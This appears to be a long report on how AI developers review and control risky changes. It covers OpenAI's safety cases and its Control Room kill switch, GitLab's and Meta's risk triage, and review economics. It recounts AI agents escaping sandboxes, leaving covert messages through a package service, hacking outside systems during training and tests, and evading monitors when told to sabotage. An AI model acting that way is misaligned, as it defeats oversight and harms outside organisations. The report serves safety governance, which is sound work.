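OpenAI has extended similar monitoring to customers who use Astra. It says users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, may have to review a paused task before it continues, while a task that runs through another company's software stops. OpenAI warns that the monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks.

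### A safety case for each job

The safety reviews that OpenAI now requires before internal use and before release would not have prevented the July incident, because the agents were still at the research stage and the main model was never going to leave that stage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* would not have helped much either, because OpenAI applies its risk assessments to released models, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. A developer therefore also needs a way to review what happens within a stage, and OpenAI has chosen safety cases.

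Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases, a type of structured argument, to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Development includes training and fine-tuning, so a developer can write a safety case long before a product exists.

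Suppose the imagined developer wants to run a new model through a set of hacking exercises. Its safety case might claim that the exercises will not harm anyone outside the company, for these reasons:

- The agents can't reach the internet. The evidence is a week of attempts by security staff to get out of the same sandbox.
- If an agent did get out, the monitor would alert someone within minutes. The evidence is a series of trials with staged escapes.
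- The person on call could then stop the exercise. The evidence is a drill, ideally held at an inconvenient hour.

The case would also list its assumptions, such as that the package service only supplies software. OpenAI's researchers might well have written down the same assumption in May 2026, and a reviewer might well have accepted it. But when the team noticed an agent using the service to leave messages, it could have checked what it saw against the written assumption. It would have known that the approval for the work no longer held, and probably whom to tell.

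OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. A developer following them would use automated and human checks to clean up its training tasks, so that a model does not earn rewards for cheating. The developer would also attack its own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the model, test every service the model could access, and record agents' actions in a form nobody can alter.

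OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to write it regardless of what it was actually doing, and monitors would then have little useful evidence.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make rigorous because new abilities can bring new kinds of behaviour. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi is unsure whether the plan would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. Full implementation matters because a safety case can easily become a form that researchers copy from the last job. A reviewer can make this less likely by asking what evidence would show the argument is wrong.

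### Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room that ties each research job to its safety case. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must be linked to an approved safety case.
2. The job's software asks Control Room for a unique identity number.
3. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
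4. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. If it does, the model produces its output.
5. If a monitoring system or a researcher decides that the job should stop, Control Room records it as terminated. The engine then refuses all its later requests.

If Control Room breaks down, the engine refuses every request until Control Room is working again, which engineers call failing closed. This prevents an accident or attack from freeing the agents by taking the service offline, but it also means that a fault in Control Room can halt research across the company. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule already applied to frontier research when OpenAI announced the system, and that the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

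A terminated job can continue to receive output for up to 35 seconds. Because there are so many requests, the system temporarily stores recent permissions, and a job can keep using a stored permission until it expires. OpenAI is working to remove the delay.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because researchers write their own software for each job and often change it. A safeguard in that software would depend on every researcher including it and never breaking it. There are far fewer inference engines, they work similarly, and no job can get output from a model without one. The film studio's gateway relies on the same idea. The remaining weakness is that a model could run outside the system, and The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks for this.

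Control Room combines human approval with automatic enforcement. Deciding whether a job is acceptably safe takes judgement, and a person can do this once, before the job starts. The software can then check thousands of times an hour that the job still has permission. Google's compiler similarly checks for exceptions that its experts have granted.

The software requires each job to be linked to an approved safety case, but this does not guarantee that the case's argument fits the job. A researcher might link a new evaluation to last month's safety case because it resembles the evaluation that case was written for, even though the new one includes twenty tasks that nobody has ever solved. If one case covers hundreds of jobs, researchers can effectively start another without further review, so the reviewer needs to have set the case's limits carefully. For example, the case could name the model,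 tools and tasks it covers, so that the platform could reject a job that used anything else.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out several other limits. The 35 seconds start only after the decision to stop the job, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. The job's own software can keep running, although it gets nothing more from the model, so a program that an agent had already started might finish its work. OpenAI has published no independent test results, and has not said how often it has used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms.

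Reducing the delay from 35 seconds to zero will make little difference if people first spend half an hour deciding what to do. The reduction matters more when a monitor can send the order to stop without waiting for a person, as The Insider says OpenAI's monitors can. A mistaken stop may set a researcher back a few hours, while a delay could let an agent reach another company's systems. It seems right to accept quite a few false alarms for the most capable models, at least if researchers can restart their jobs quickly.

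### Testing the monitors against July and September

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have given the team more than 30 hours to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face.

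The result is good news, but a failure would have been alarming, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. The result shows that the monitor can now recognise those kinds of behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor would recognise others.

Agents in a live incident, unlike those in the recording, might also notice the monitor and hide what they were doing. This is a realistic concern because Astra could evade some of OpenAI's monitors when evaluators told it to commit sabotage. A replay of one incident also doesn't show how many false alarms the same system would raise on an ordinary day, and a team that gets dozens of alerts in a morning may not read the next one carefully. Finally, the replay doesn't test how staff would respond. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May,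 and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had understood it and acted.

An incident in September was a better test, because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings, gained limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. In July, the agents had been back on the internet for eleven days before an alert exposed them.

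This is evidence that detection had improved. It is less reassuring about containment, because the model got out through a settings mistake only a month after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation. The improved barriers may still have helped, since the access was more limited this time and the known consequences were slight. But each change to a network can open a new gap, so a developer can't treat isolation as finished. OpenAI says it is investing in automated attacks on its own barriers, and running them after every network change would be a good use of them.

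OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet. The company could absorb the delay, but it did not know whether its competitors were being equally careful. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position and has proposed common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Anthropic has also delayed some training by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

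### Tests that someone else sets up

OpenAI's platform protects only the work that runs on it. In early August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had gained access to the internet and hacked another organisation's system. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration by an independent company testing the model for Meta, so even excellent sandboxes at Meta itself would not have prevented it.

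Anthropic had a similar problem with misconfigured tests. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the evaluations dated back to April and that harmful software published by one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July, about three months after the earliest tests.

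Wrong settings are among the easier problems to check for automatically. Before a test begins, the platform can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and block the test if the connection succeeds. It can repeat the attempt every few minutes in case somebody changes the network during the test. This would catch a sandbox left open by mistake, but it wouldn't stop an agent that finds an unknown flaw.

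A developer can require the same check from an outside tester and ask to see the result before giving access to the model. It can also keep the model on its own machines and let the tester send requests to it. The tester would still control the sandbox, but the developer could monitor the model's output and cut off access if an agent escaped. This works only if the tester doesn't need a copy of the model and both sides have agreed who responds to alerts outside working hours.

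A test becomes less independent the more closely the developer supervises it. A company that can read every exchange and stop the work at any moment might interrupt a test about to produce an embarrassing result. Assessors embedded in the company face much the same problem. One compromise would be to let the developer stop a test only for a suspected escape, and to require it to give the tester a written reason that the tester may publish.

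## Sorting changes by risk

OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent. No developer could do this for every change its staff make, so developers need a quicker way to decide how closely to review most changes. A change can get a full review, in which specialists examine it for days or weeks, a light review, such as a checklist that one person looks over, or it can take the self-service path. Developers usually sort changes by asking a few questions of the people who made them, who know the changes best but also want to ship them.

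### GitLab's questionnaire

GitLab, a company that makes tools for programmers, has published its sorting rules in unusual detail. GitLab's *Security Review Framework* is a draft that the company has only tried in a dry run, so it is a good illustration of how such a system works but no evidence of how well. It applies to new product features, ideally while a team is still designing them:

1. The product team adds a label to its proposal to request a review.
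2. Software posts twelve yes-or-no questions. Five are mostly about design, such as whether the feature handles personal data or connects to an outside service. Seven are about infrastructure, such as whether it needs a new database.
3. A single yes brings in the security team for that subject. If every answer is no, the product team gets self-service guidance.
4. The product team fills in a longer questionnaire for each security team involved, and each answer earns points.
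5. Software adds up the points. A total of 15 or more is critical, 12 to 14 is high, 8 to 11 is medium, and anything lower is low.
6. Critical and high features join a queue for human review. Medium and low ones get self-service guidance.

For a critical feature, security staff work out how someone might attack it, examine its design and code, and try to break into it. They aim to spend up to ten days on each of three stages. For a feature with a high score, they follow much the same steps but concentrate on what has changed and aim for five days a stage. For a medium or low score, the product team checks its own work against the company's standards and fixes whatever the automated scanners find.

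The draft is inconsistent about medium scores. In the process diagram, changes with these scores go to self-service, but in another passage security staff conduct medium-level reviews. GitLab would need to resolve this before using the framework, because many doubtful cases will probably score in the middle.

### The three changes, scored

The imagined developer would have to adapt these questions, because GitLab did not write them for AI models. The scores below use the design questionnaire and assume people have to sign in to use the chatbot. A cell has two numbers where the answer depends on the builder's judgement.

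| Question | New frontier model | Prompt edit | Ticket agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any initial question get a yes? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Sensitive data (1–4) | 4 | 1 or 4 | 4 |
| How many people can reach it (1–5) | 4 | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Change to the system's architecture (1–4) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Complexity (2–3) | 2 or 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Size of the launch (0–3) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 or 16, critical | 8 or 11, medium, if anyone scores it | 11 or 12, medium or high |

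The frontier model gets a full review, but only because it scores points for handling personal data, having many users and coming with a big announcement. None of the questions cover what the model could help someone do, so a model that could help design a weapon would score the same as one that couldn't.

The product manager could truthfully answer no to all twelve initial questions about her prompt edit, and nobody would score it. If she answered yes because users tell the chatbot personal things, the edit would still be classed as self-service. The questionnaire is meant to find threats to data and systems, and this edit doesn't threaten either.

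The developer could ask a factual question, such as whether an edit changes when the chatbot refers people to a doctor or a helpline. Software could often check the answer against the text. This would be better than asking whether the edit might harm a vulnerable user. The product manager would probably say no to that, because she didn't think of such a user when she wrote the edit.

A one-point difference in score determines how the ticket agent is reviewed. Its builder could accurately describe it as internal tooling that customers can't use, which scores 1, or as a feature limited to certain roles, which scores 2. A score of 1 makes the agent medium risk and leaves the support team to check its own work, while a 2 leads to three stages of human review. Because anyone can send the agent text through the public ticket form, a more cautious builder might give it a 5, which would make it critical.

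Adding up points also lets low scores offset a serious one. The ticket agent gets the maximum score for sensitive data but is still rated medium on the lower reading. GitLab partly addresses this by flagging any feature with the maximum data score for its data security team. But the flag is a label on the review request, and according to the diagram, only critical and high features get such a request. The data security team also promises only its best effort because it is short-staffed. A simpler rule would send any feature with the maximum data score to a human reviewer, whatever its total.

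The framework also lists a score of up to five points for past security problems but leaves it out of the formula. If it counted, an earlier incident could raise the ticket agent's score from 11 to 16. The past-problems score seems worth including, since a record of incidents depends much less on the builder's optimism.

### Meta's instant decisions

Meta has sorted changes this way on a far larger scale. For years, its staff assessed nearly all new features of Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook for risks such as breaches of privacy and harm to children, and had to approve them before they could reach billions of users. Privacy reviews became compulsory because the company agreed in 2012 to oversight by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

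Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported for NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. According to internal documents they obtained, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision would identify risks and list requirements, and the team itself would confirm that it had met them before launch. People would still review some projects, including those with new risks, but no longer by default. Allyn and Bond say the product team would now choose whether to request human review.

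Several former employees objected to the plan. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected more harm if products launched faster and with less internal opposition. Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because outsiders regularly find problems in Meta's new products that the company should have taken more seriously.

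Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more favourable to automation. She thought it could reduce duplicated work, and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need to automate more, with people checking the systems.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. When Fortune asked about NPR's report, Meta neither confirmed nor denied the details (Burleigh, 2025, *Meta wants to replace its human workers with AI*).

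Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said staff write down in advance the decisions that need no discussion, such as rules for deleting data, and software applies them. If the software flags a problem or has no rule to apply, the question goes to a person.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A rule that every new product must delete certain data on schedule is close to a secure default, and software can apply it without judgement. But using software to decide which rules apply, based on a team's description, does involve judgement, and a mistake could leave out an important rule. A company that makes mostly minor changes could also automate 90% of its assessments, all of them low-risk.

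The main difficulty is telling which changes are low-risk. Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and violent content, according to documents reported by NPR. Some changes in these areas are minor, such as a new button colour on teenagers' accounts. But a team in a hurry could easily describe a new way for strangers to message teenagers as minor too, and an instant decision would rely on that description.

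In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, says that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. He says experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start, but AI now fills in many of those forms, finds the applicable requirements, and looks for problems in proposals and code. In most cases AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact questions.

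Filling in forms automatically could improve the sorting as well as save time, because software can look up which data a feature uses instead of relying on the builder's memory. The double-checking is harder to assess because Protti doesn't explain whether an expert looks at every first pass or only some.

He also claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures. He doesn't say what share of reviews finish without a person, how often experts overrule the AI, or what the audits that Meta mentioned in 2025 have found. The most useful figure would be the number of features that passed review and later caused the kind of harm a reviewer should have caught, especially beside the same figure for the years when people did nearly all the reviews. He doesn't give that figure either, so outsiders can tell that Meta's reviews have probably become faster, but not whether they have become better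 or worse.

### When a new model needs new tests

New models are harder to sort with a questionnaire, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone tests it. Capability thresholds like OpenAI's help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs, but the developer first has to decide when to test it.

Under the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), developers are to choose "trigger points" at which they will run lighter tests, such as automated ones. A trigger could be a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development, a length of time, or a change in who can use the model or which tools it can access. If the results are worrying, the developer tests more widely or carries out a full assessment. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies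 with the most advanced models.

Training compute is a convenient trigger for repeating tests because a developer knows how much it is using before the model is finished. It might retest, for example, whenever a model has used four times as much compute as the last one it tested. But OpenAI says it can now improve models with less new training, so a rule based only on training compute could miss an important improvement. The developer could also retest after a large jump on a general benchmark, which would catch such a model, but only once somebody had run the benchmark. Testing at a fixed interval, such as every three months, would help with improvements too gradual to set off either trigger.

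A full assessment takes much longer than these tests. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most kinds of evaluation, and a company that releases a new variant every few weeks could hardly keep up. They therefore allow lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. For each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks, the new model must meet these conditions:

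- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, ignoring increases too small to raise the risk materially.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that is likely to raise the risk materially.

The older model must have been through a full assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the older model to make the comparison, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

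If the new model qualifies for a given risk, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to test for that risk or give outside researchers free access to study it after release. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the developer doesn't have to publish summaries for a model that qualifies.

This exemption is sensible for, say, a smaller and cheaper copy of an approved model. Its weakness is that the developer has to consider only the differences it knows about. Quick benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, and a variant with identical scores could still be more inclined to flatter users, as GPT-4o was after its 2025 update, or to ignore a restriction. A developer that hadn't looked for such a change could sincerely report that it knew of none. Running a short test of behaviour on every variant would make the exemption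 safer with little extra work.

If a developer compares each variant with the one before, ten immaterial improvements could add up to a much more dangerous model. Comparing every variant with the same fully assessed model would be safer. If that model later turns out to be a bad reference, Samwald and colleagues give the developer six months to find another or do the work it skipped, which seems a long time when people are already using the variant.

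### Names that lower the review

Under OpenAI's framework, a team that calls its model "not frontier" or its update "minor" may avoid a lot of work. The description will often be accurate. OpenAI leaves doubtful cases to its Safety Advisory Group, which helps as long as the team recognises that its case is doubtful.

The word "preview" is more ambiguous. A preview for fifty trusted testers is safer than a full release because the developer can watch how they use the model and quickly withdraw it, but a preview open to anyone gives an attacker the same abilities as a finished product.

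Under GitLab's scoring, the size of the announcement alone can change the level of review. If the imagined developer released its frontier model with as little publicity as possible, the total score would fall by three points, moving the release from critical to high, and the target for each stage of review would fall from ten days to five. There is some reason to count publicity, because it increases the number of people, including attackers, who will try a new feature, but it doesn't change what the model can do.

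Samwald and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring a full assessment before a developer places a model on the market. This requirement depends more on what the developer does than on what it calls the release. A developer could similarly base its own rules on how many people will have access, whether it can withdraw the model, and how the model scored on tests.

### Changes that nobody submits

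A questionnaire can only sort the changes that teams submit. GitLab's process begins when a product team asks for a review, so a team that sees no risk in its feature may never ask. xAI had a more serious version of this problem with Grok's system prompt in 2025.

The unauthorised edit in May, which led Grok to bring up "white genocide", followed another in February. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* reports that xAI also called the February change unauthorised and blamed it on a former OpenAI employee. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes a deleted post, probably about the February change, in which Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote that an employee had thought the edit would help and had made it without asking anyone for confirmation.

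After the May incident, xAI published its prompts and promised that employees could no longer edit them without review. It also set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that its automated systems had missed, according to the statement in VentureBeat.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to code separate from the prompt, rather than an employee's edit to the prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions.

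xAI's staff ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Most of this looks like ordinary advice about style, and a reviewer might well have approved it. But when Grok matched the tone of an extremist's post, it produced an extremist reply.

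xAI had promised to review changes to the prompt, but this change was a code update. In the statement Engadget quotes, xAI doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the update, so either the new rule failed or it did not apply. The update affected users just as a direct edit to the prompt would have. xAI said it had removed the old code and reorganised the system to prevent further abuse, and it published the new prompt.

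Publishing the prompts did not help in July either. Willison points out that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, so the public had no chance to object to it. He recommends that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use, because its manual process was inadequate.

The monitoring was slow as well. The update stayed live for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon on 8 July. xAI says it saw the bad replies that morning, so at least three hours passed before it disabled the chatbot. Its staff spent some of that time looking for the cause, which they could have done after switching Grok off or returning to the previous day's version.

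The imagined developer could avoid much of this by checking the instructions as they reach the model. Software would compare the complete prompt with the last approved copy, ignoring parts that normally vary, such as the date. If the two differed, the software would keep using the approved copy and alert a reviewer, whether the difference came from an employee, a code update or a forgotten file. Like OpenAI's Control Room, this check would work because every request has to pass through the same place.

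### When to assess a change again

A change can be sorted correctly and still become more dangerous later. OpenAI names new training, new integrations and serious incidents as reasons to reassess a model. Samwald and colleagues list others, including near misses, in which someone could easily have been harmed but nobody was, and incidents involving a similar model, even another company's. A developer should also reassess a model if it lets the model spend more compute on each answer, or if better tests suggest that the earlier results were wrong. If the developer deliberately changes a model already on the market in a way that undermines the case for its safety, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

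Smaller changes need similar triggers, and a platform can detect many of these changes. The imagined developer could sort the ticket agent again whenever someone gives it a new tool, replaces the model behind it, or adds people from outside the support team to its channel. It should also rerun the chatbot's test conversations with every new model, even if the prompt hasn't changed.

Software is less likely to detect a change in what people use a tool for. Suppose the support manager begins using the agent's summaries to decide which customers get refunds. The agent's permissions and audience stay the same, but a mistake in a summary can now cost someone money. The developer would depend on the manager to report this change, so it should ask each tool's owner every few months what people use the tool for.

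Self-service edits also need a limit on how many can accumulate without review. For example, after ten such edits to a chatbot's prompt, the next one could go to a reviewer, however minor it looks. The reviewer should read the whole prompt, because a sentence about matching the user's tone may be harmless on its own but work badly with one that someone else added earlier.

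## The arithmetic of limited review time

Changes that need human review under the imagined developer's rules join a queue. The developer can use simple arithmetic to estimate how long the queue will take to clear, which reviews are most valuable, and how many dangerous changes its sorting will miss. The developer's figures are all illustrative, and a real company would need its own.

### How quickly a queue grows

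Suppose the reviewers can finish 100 reviews a month. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time between submitting a change and getting an answer is:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 80 changes a month, this is a twentieth of a month, or 1.5 days.

| Changes submitted per month (illustrative) | Average number waiting or under review | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
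| 80 | 4 | 1.5 days |
| 95 | 19 | 6 days |
| 99 | 99 | 30 days |

The delay grows so fast because changes arrive irregularly. In a quiet week the reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the unused hours for a busy week. The less spare time a team has, the longer it takes to clear a backlog, and a team that is almost fully occupied can take months.

The model assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary randomly around a steady average, and that the reviewers work together on one change at a time. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that the rates stay the same long enough for the average wait to settle, which would take many years with 99 changes a month and an empty queue at the start. In practice, changes bunch together before a big launch, which makes the delays worse. If 110 changes arrive each month, the backlog keeps growing by about ten a month.

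A self-service path can therefore help even the changes that don't use it. If the developer moves 15 of 95 monthly changes to self-service, the average time for the other 80 falls from 6 days to 1.5. But those 15 will probably be the easiest. If each takes a quarter as long to review as the average change, the others will still wait about 4 days.

Reviewers' pace also changes when the queue gets longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output of code changes with AI. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. People reviewed more changes than before, but the company kept up mostly by moving review to automated tools. The share of changes with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while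 the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so some of the human reviews that automation replaced may have achieved little. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents, and they claim only that quality did not suddenly drop. They advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to monitor which code people no longer review. This seems right, because otherwise busy reviewers will make that choice themselves by approving changes quickly.

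*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure at many organisations and a dispute about how to respond. Some people think human review keeps AI from making software teams more productive, while others want a person to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has adopted an extreme form of the first view and instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

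### What an hour of review is worth

A developer that can't review everything carefully should spend its time where it prevents the most harm. The expected value of reviewing a change is:

value = p × L × (1 − d) × r

- p is the chance that the change has a serious flaw.
- L is the loss if the flaw goes into use.
- d is the share of such flaws that the secure defaults already stop.
- r is the share of the remaining flaws that a reviewer would find.

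Dividing by the hours the review takes gives its value per hour.

Suppose a new tool has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that would cost $100,000, and an 8-hour review has a 60% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. With no defaults, each hour of review is worth 0.05 × $100,000 × 0.6 / 8, or $375. If the defaults stop 90% of such flaws, each hour is worth $37.50, which is probably less than the reviewer costs.

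Even if an 8-hour review has a low average value per hour, the first half hour, when the reviewer asks what the tool is for and who will see its output, can be very useful. If those questions alone reveal 20% of the remaining flaws, that half hour is worth $200 an hour, and the other seven and a half hours are worth about $27 an hour. A short conversation would then be a much better choice than either a full review or none.

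A developer can also easily overestimate d. Suppose nine in ten flaws cost $10,000 each and the tenth costs $910,000, so the average is still $100,000. Defaults that stop the nine cheap flaws prevent 90% of the flaws but only 9% of the expected loss. If the reviewer is as likely to find the expensive flaw as the cheap ones, the review is still worth about $341 an hour. This is a realistic case because platform teams usually automate the common problems first, and the expensive ones may be unusual. The developer should therefore estimate the share of the loss that its defaults prevent, which is harder than counting flaws.

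### How much to spend in total

The value per hour helps a developer choose between reviews, but it doesn't determine how many reviewers to hire. Economists have studied a similar problem, how much a company should spend on security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, start with the expected loss, which is the chance of an attack (t), multiplied by the chance that it succeeds (v, the vulnerability) and the resulting loss (λ). Spending an amount z lowers the vulnerability from v to S, and each further dollar helps less than the last. The company then chooses z to maximise its net benefit:

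net benefit = (v − S) × t × λ − z

It should keep spending until one more dollar would prevent only one more dollar of expected loss.

Suppose an attack on a developer has a 50% chance of happening and a 40% chance of succeeding if it does, and a successful attack would cost the developer $2 million. The expected loss is $400,000. If $100,000 of security work halves the vulnerability, it prevents $200,000 of expected loss. If another $100,000 only reduces the vulnerability to a third of its original level, it prevents about $67,000 more and isn't worth buying. With a smooth curve through these points, the best amount to spend is exactly $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss.

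For two broad classes of such curves, including this one, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. They left open whether the limit holds more generally. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson shows that it doesn't, by constructing a case under the same assumptions in which the best amount is close to 50%. When he relaxes one technical condition, it comes close to 100%. In the most extreme cases, each dollar helps almost as much as the last until the threat is nearly gone, so it makes sense to keep spending. Willemson also sees no reason to assume that the original curves match any real system. A developer therefore shouldn't use 37% as a rule for its budget.

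A less famous result of the model is probably more useful for review. A company may do best to spend little on its most vulnerable systems, because they can cost too much to protect, and concentrate on moderately vulnerable ones. An agent that reads messages from strangers may be among the most vulnerable, since no amount of review will make it immune to prompt injection. The developer would do better to restrict what the agent can access and use the review time on other systems.

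The model also includes only the company's own losses. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) modifies it to include externalities, which are costs that fall on other people. If the attack in the example would cost the developer's customers another $6 million, the best amount to spend for everyone together would be $300,000, but a developer that ignored its customers' losses would still spend $100,000.

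*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) extends the original model to include an attacker who, like the defender, makes decisions. It finds that the defender should then generally spend substantially more. An AI agent that searches for a way around a barrier poses a similar problem, even if nobody intended it to attack.

The original Gordon-Loeb model covers a single period, so it can't help a company decide when to spend. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) point out that attacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new flaw. In their model, each attack temporarily makes another more likely. They calculate that a company does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by fixing the amount beforehand.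 For the same reason, a developer could keep some review hours free for the weeks after an incident.

### Why rare disasters need a different rule

Gordon and Loeb say their model is not intended for potentially catastrophic losses. The value-per-hour formula has the same limitation, because it treats one enormous loss as equivalent to many small ones with the same total. A company can learn from small losses and compensate the people it harmed, but it can't compensate people who have died.

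Even a developer that accepts this equivalence would struggle to use the formula. Suppose a new frontier model could contribute to an attack that costs $100 billion. One expert puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, and another puts it at 1 in 100 million. If 2,000 hours of review would catch half the dangerous flaws, the review is worth $250 an hour on the first estimate and 25 cents an hour on the second. The first figure is more than six times the hourly value of reviewing a tool behind good defaults, and the second is 1/150 of that value.

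Experience won't settle the disagreement. If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. A hundred releases without a disaster would still be compatible with a 3% chance of disaster per release, which is 3,000 times the more pessimistic expert's estimate.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, mention the American aviation rule that failures preventing a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of flight. They consider estimates of AI risk far too unreliable for such a rule to determine what a developer does. They recommend that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations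 for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds are already the most common method in developers' safety frameworks.

A capability threshold is also harder to manipulate than a limit on estimated risk, which Koessler and colleagues warn may give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A team that wants to launch could lower its estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and nobody could prove it wrong. The team would have more trouble denying that its model had broken into a well-protected test system.

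Setting a fixed threshold still requires a judgement about risk, and a model just below it may be almost as dangerous as one just above. But with a threshold, the decision to review a model doesn't depend on a very uncertain number. The imagined developer should set aside the hours for its frontier model first, and rank only its other changes by value per hour. It would also need separate staff for that review, because a team that finishes 100 ordinary reviews a month, at 8 hours each, has 800 hours, and the frontier model alone would occupy it for two and a half months.

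### What an audit can find

Ranking changes by value helps only if the ranking includes the dangerous ones. Suppose the developer makes 1,000 changes, of which 20 are high-risk, and its questionnaire flags 18 of those 20 and no others. The remaining 982 changes take the self-service path, including the two high-risk changes that the questionnaire missed.

The developer audits a random 5% of those 982 changes, which is 49. Its chance of finding at least one of the two high-risk changes is only about 10%, even if the auditor recognises every high-risk change she sees. She would have to audit nearly 290 changes to have an even chance.

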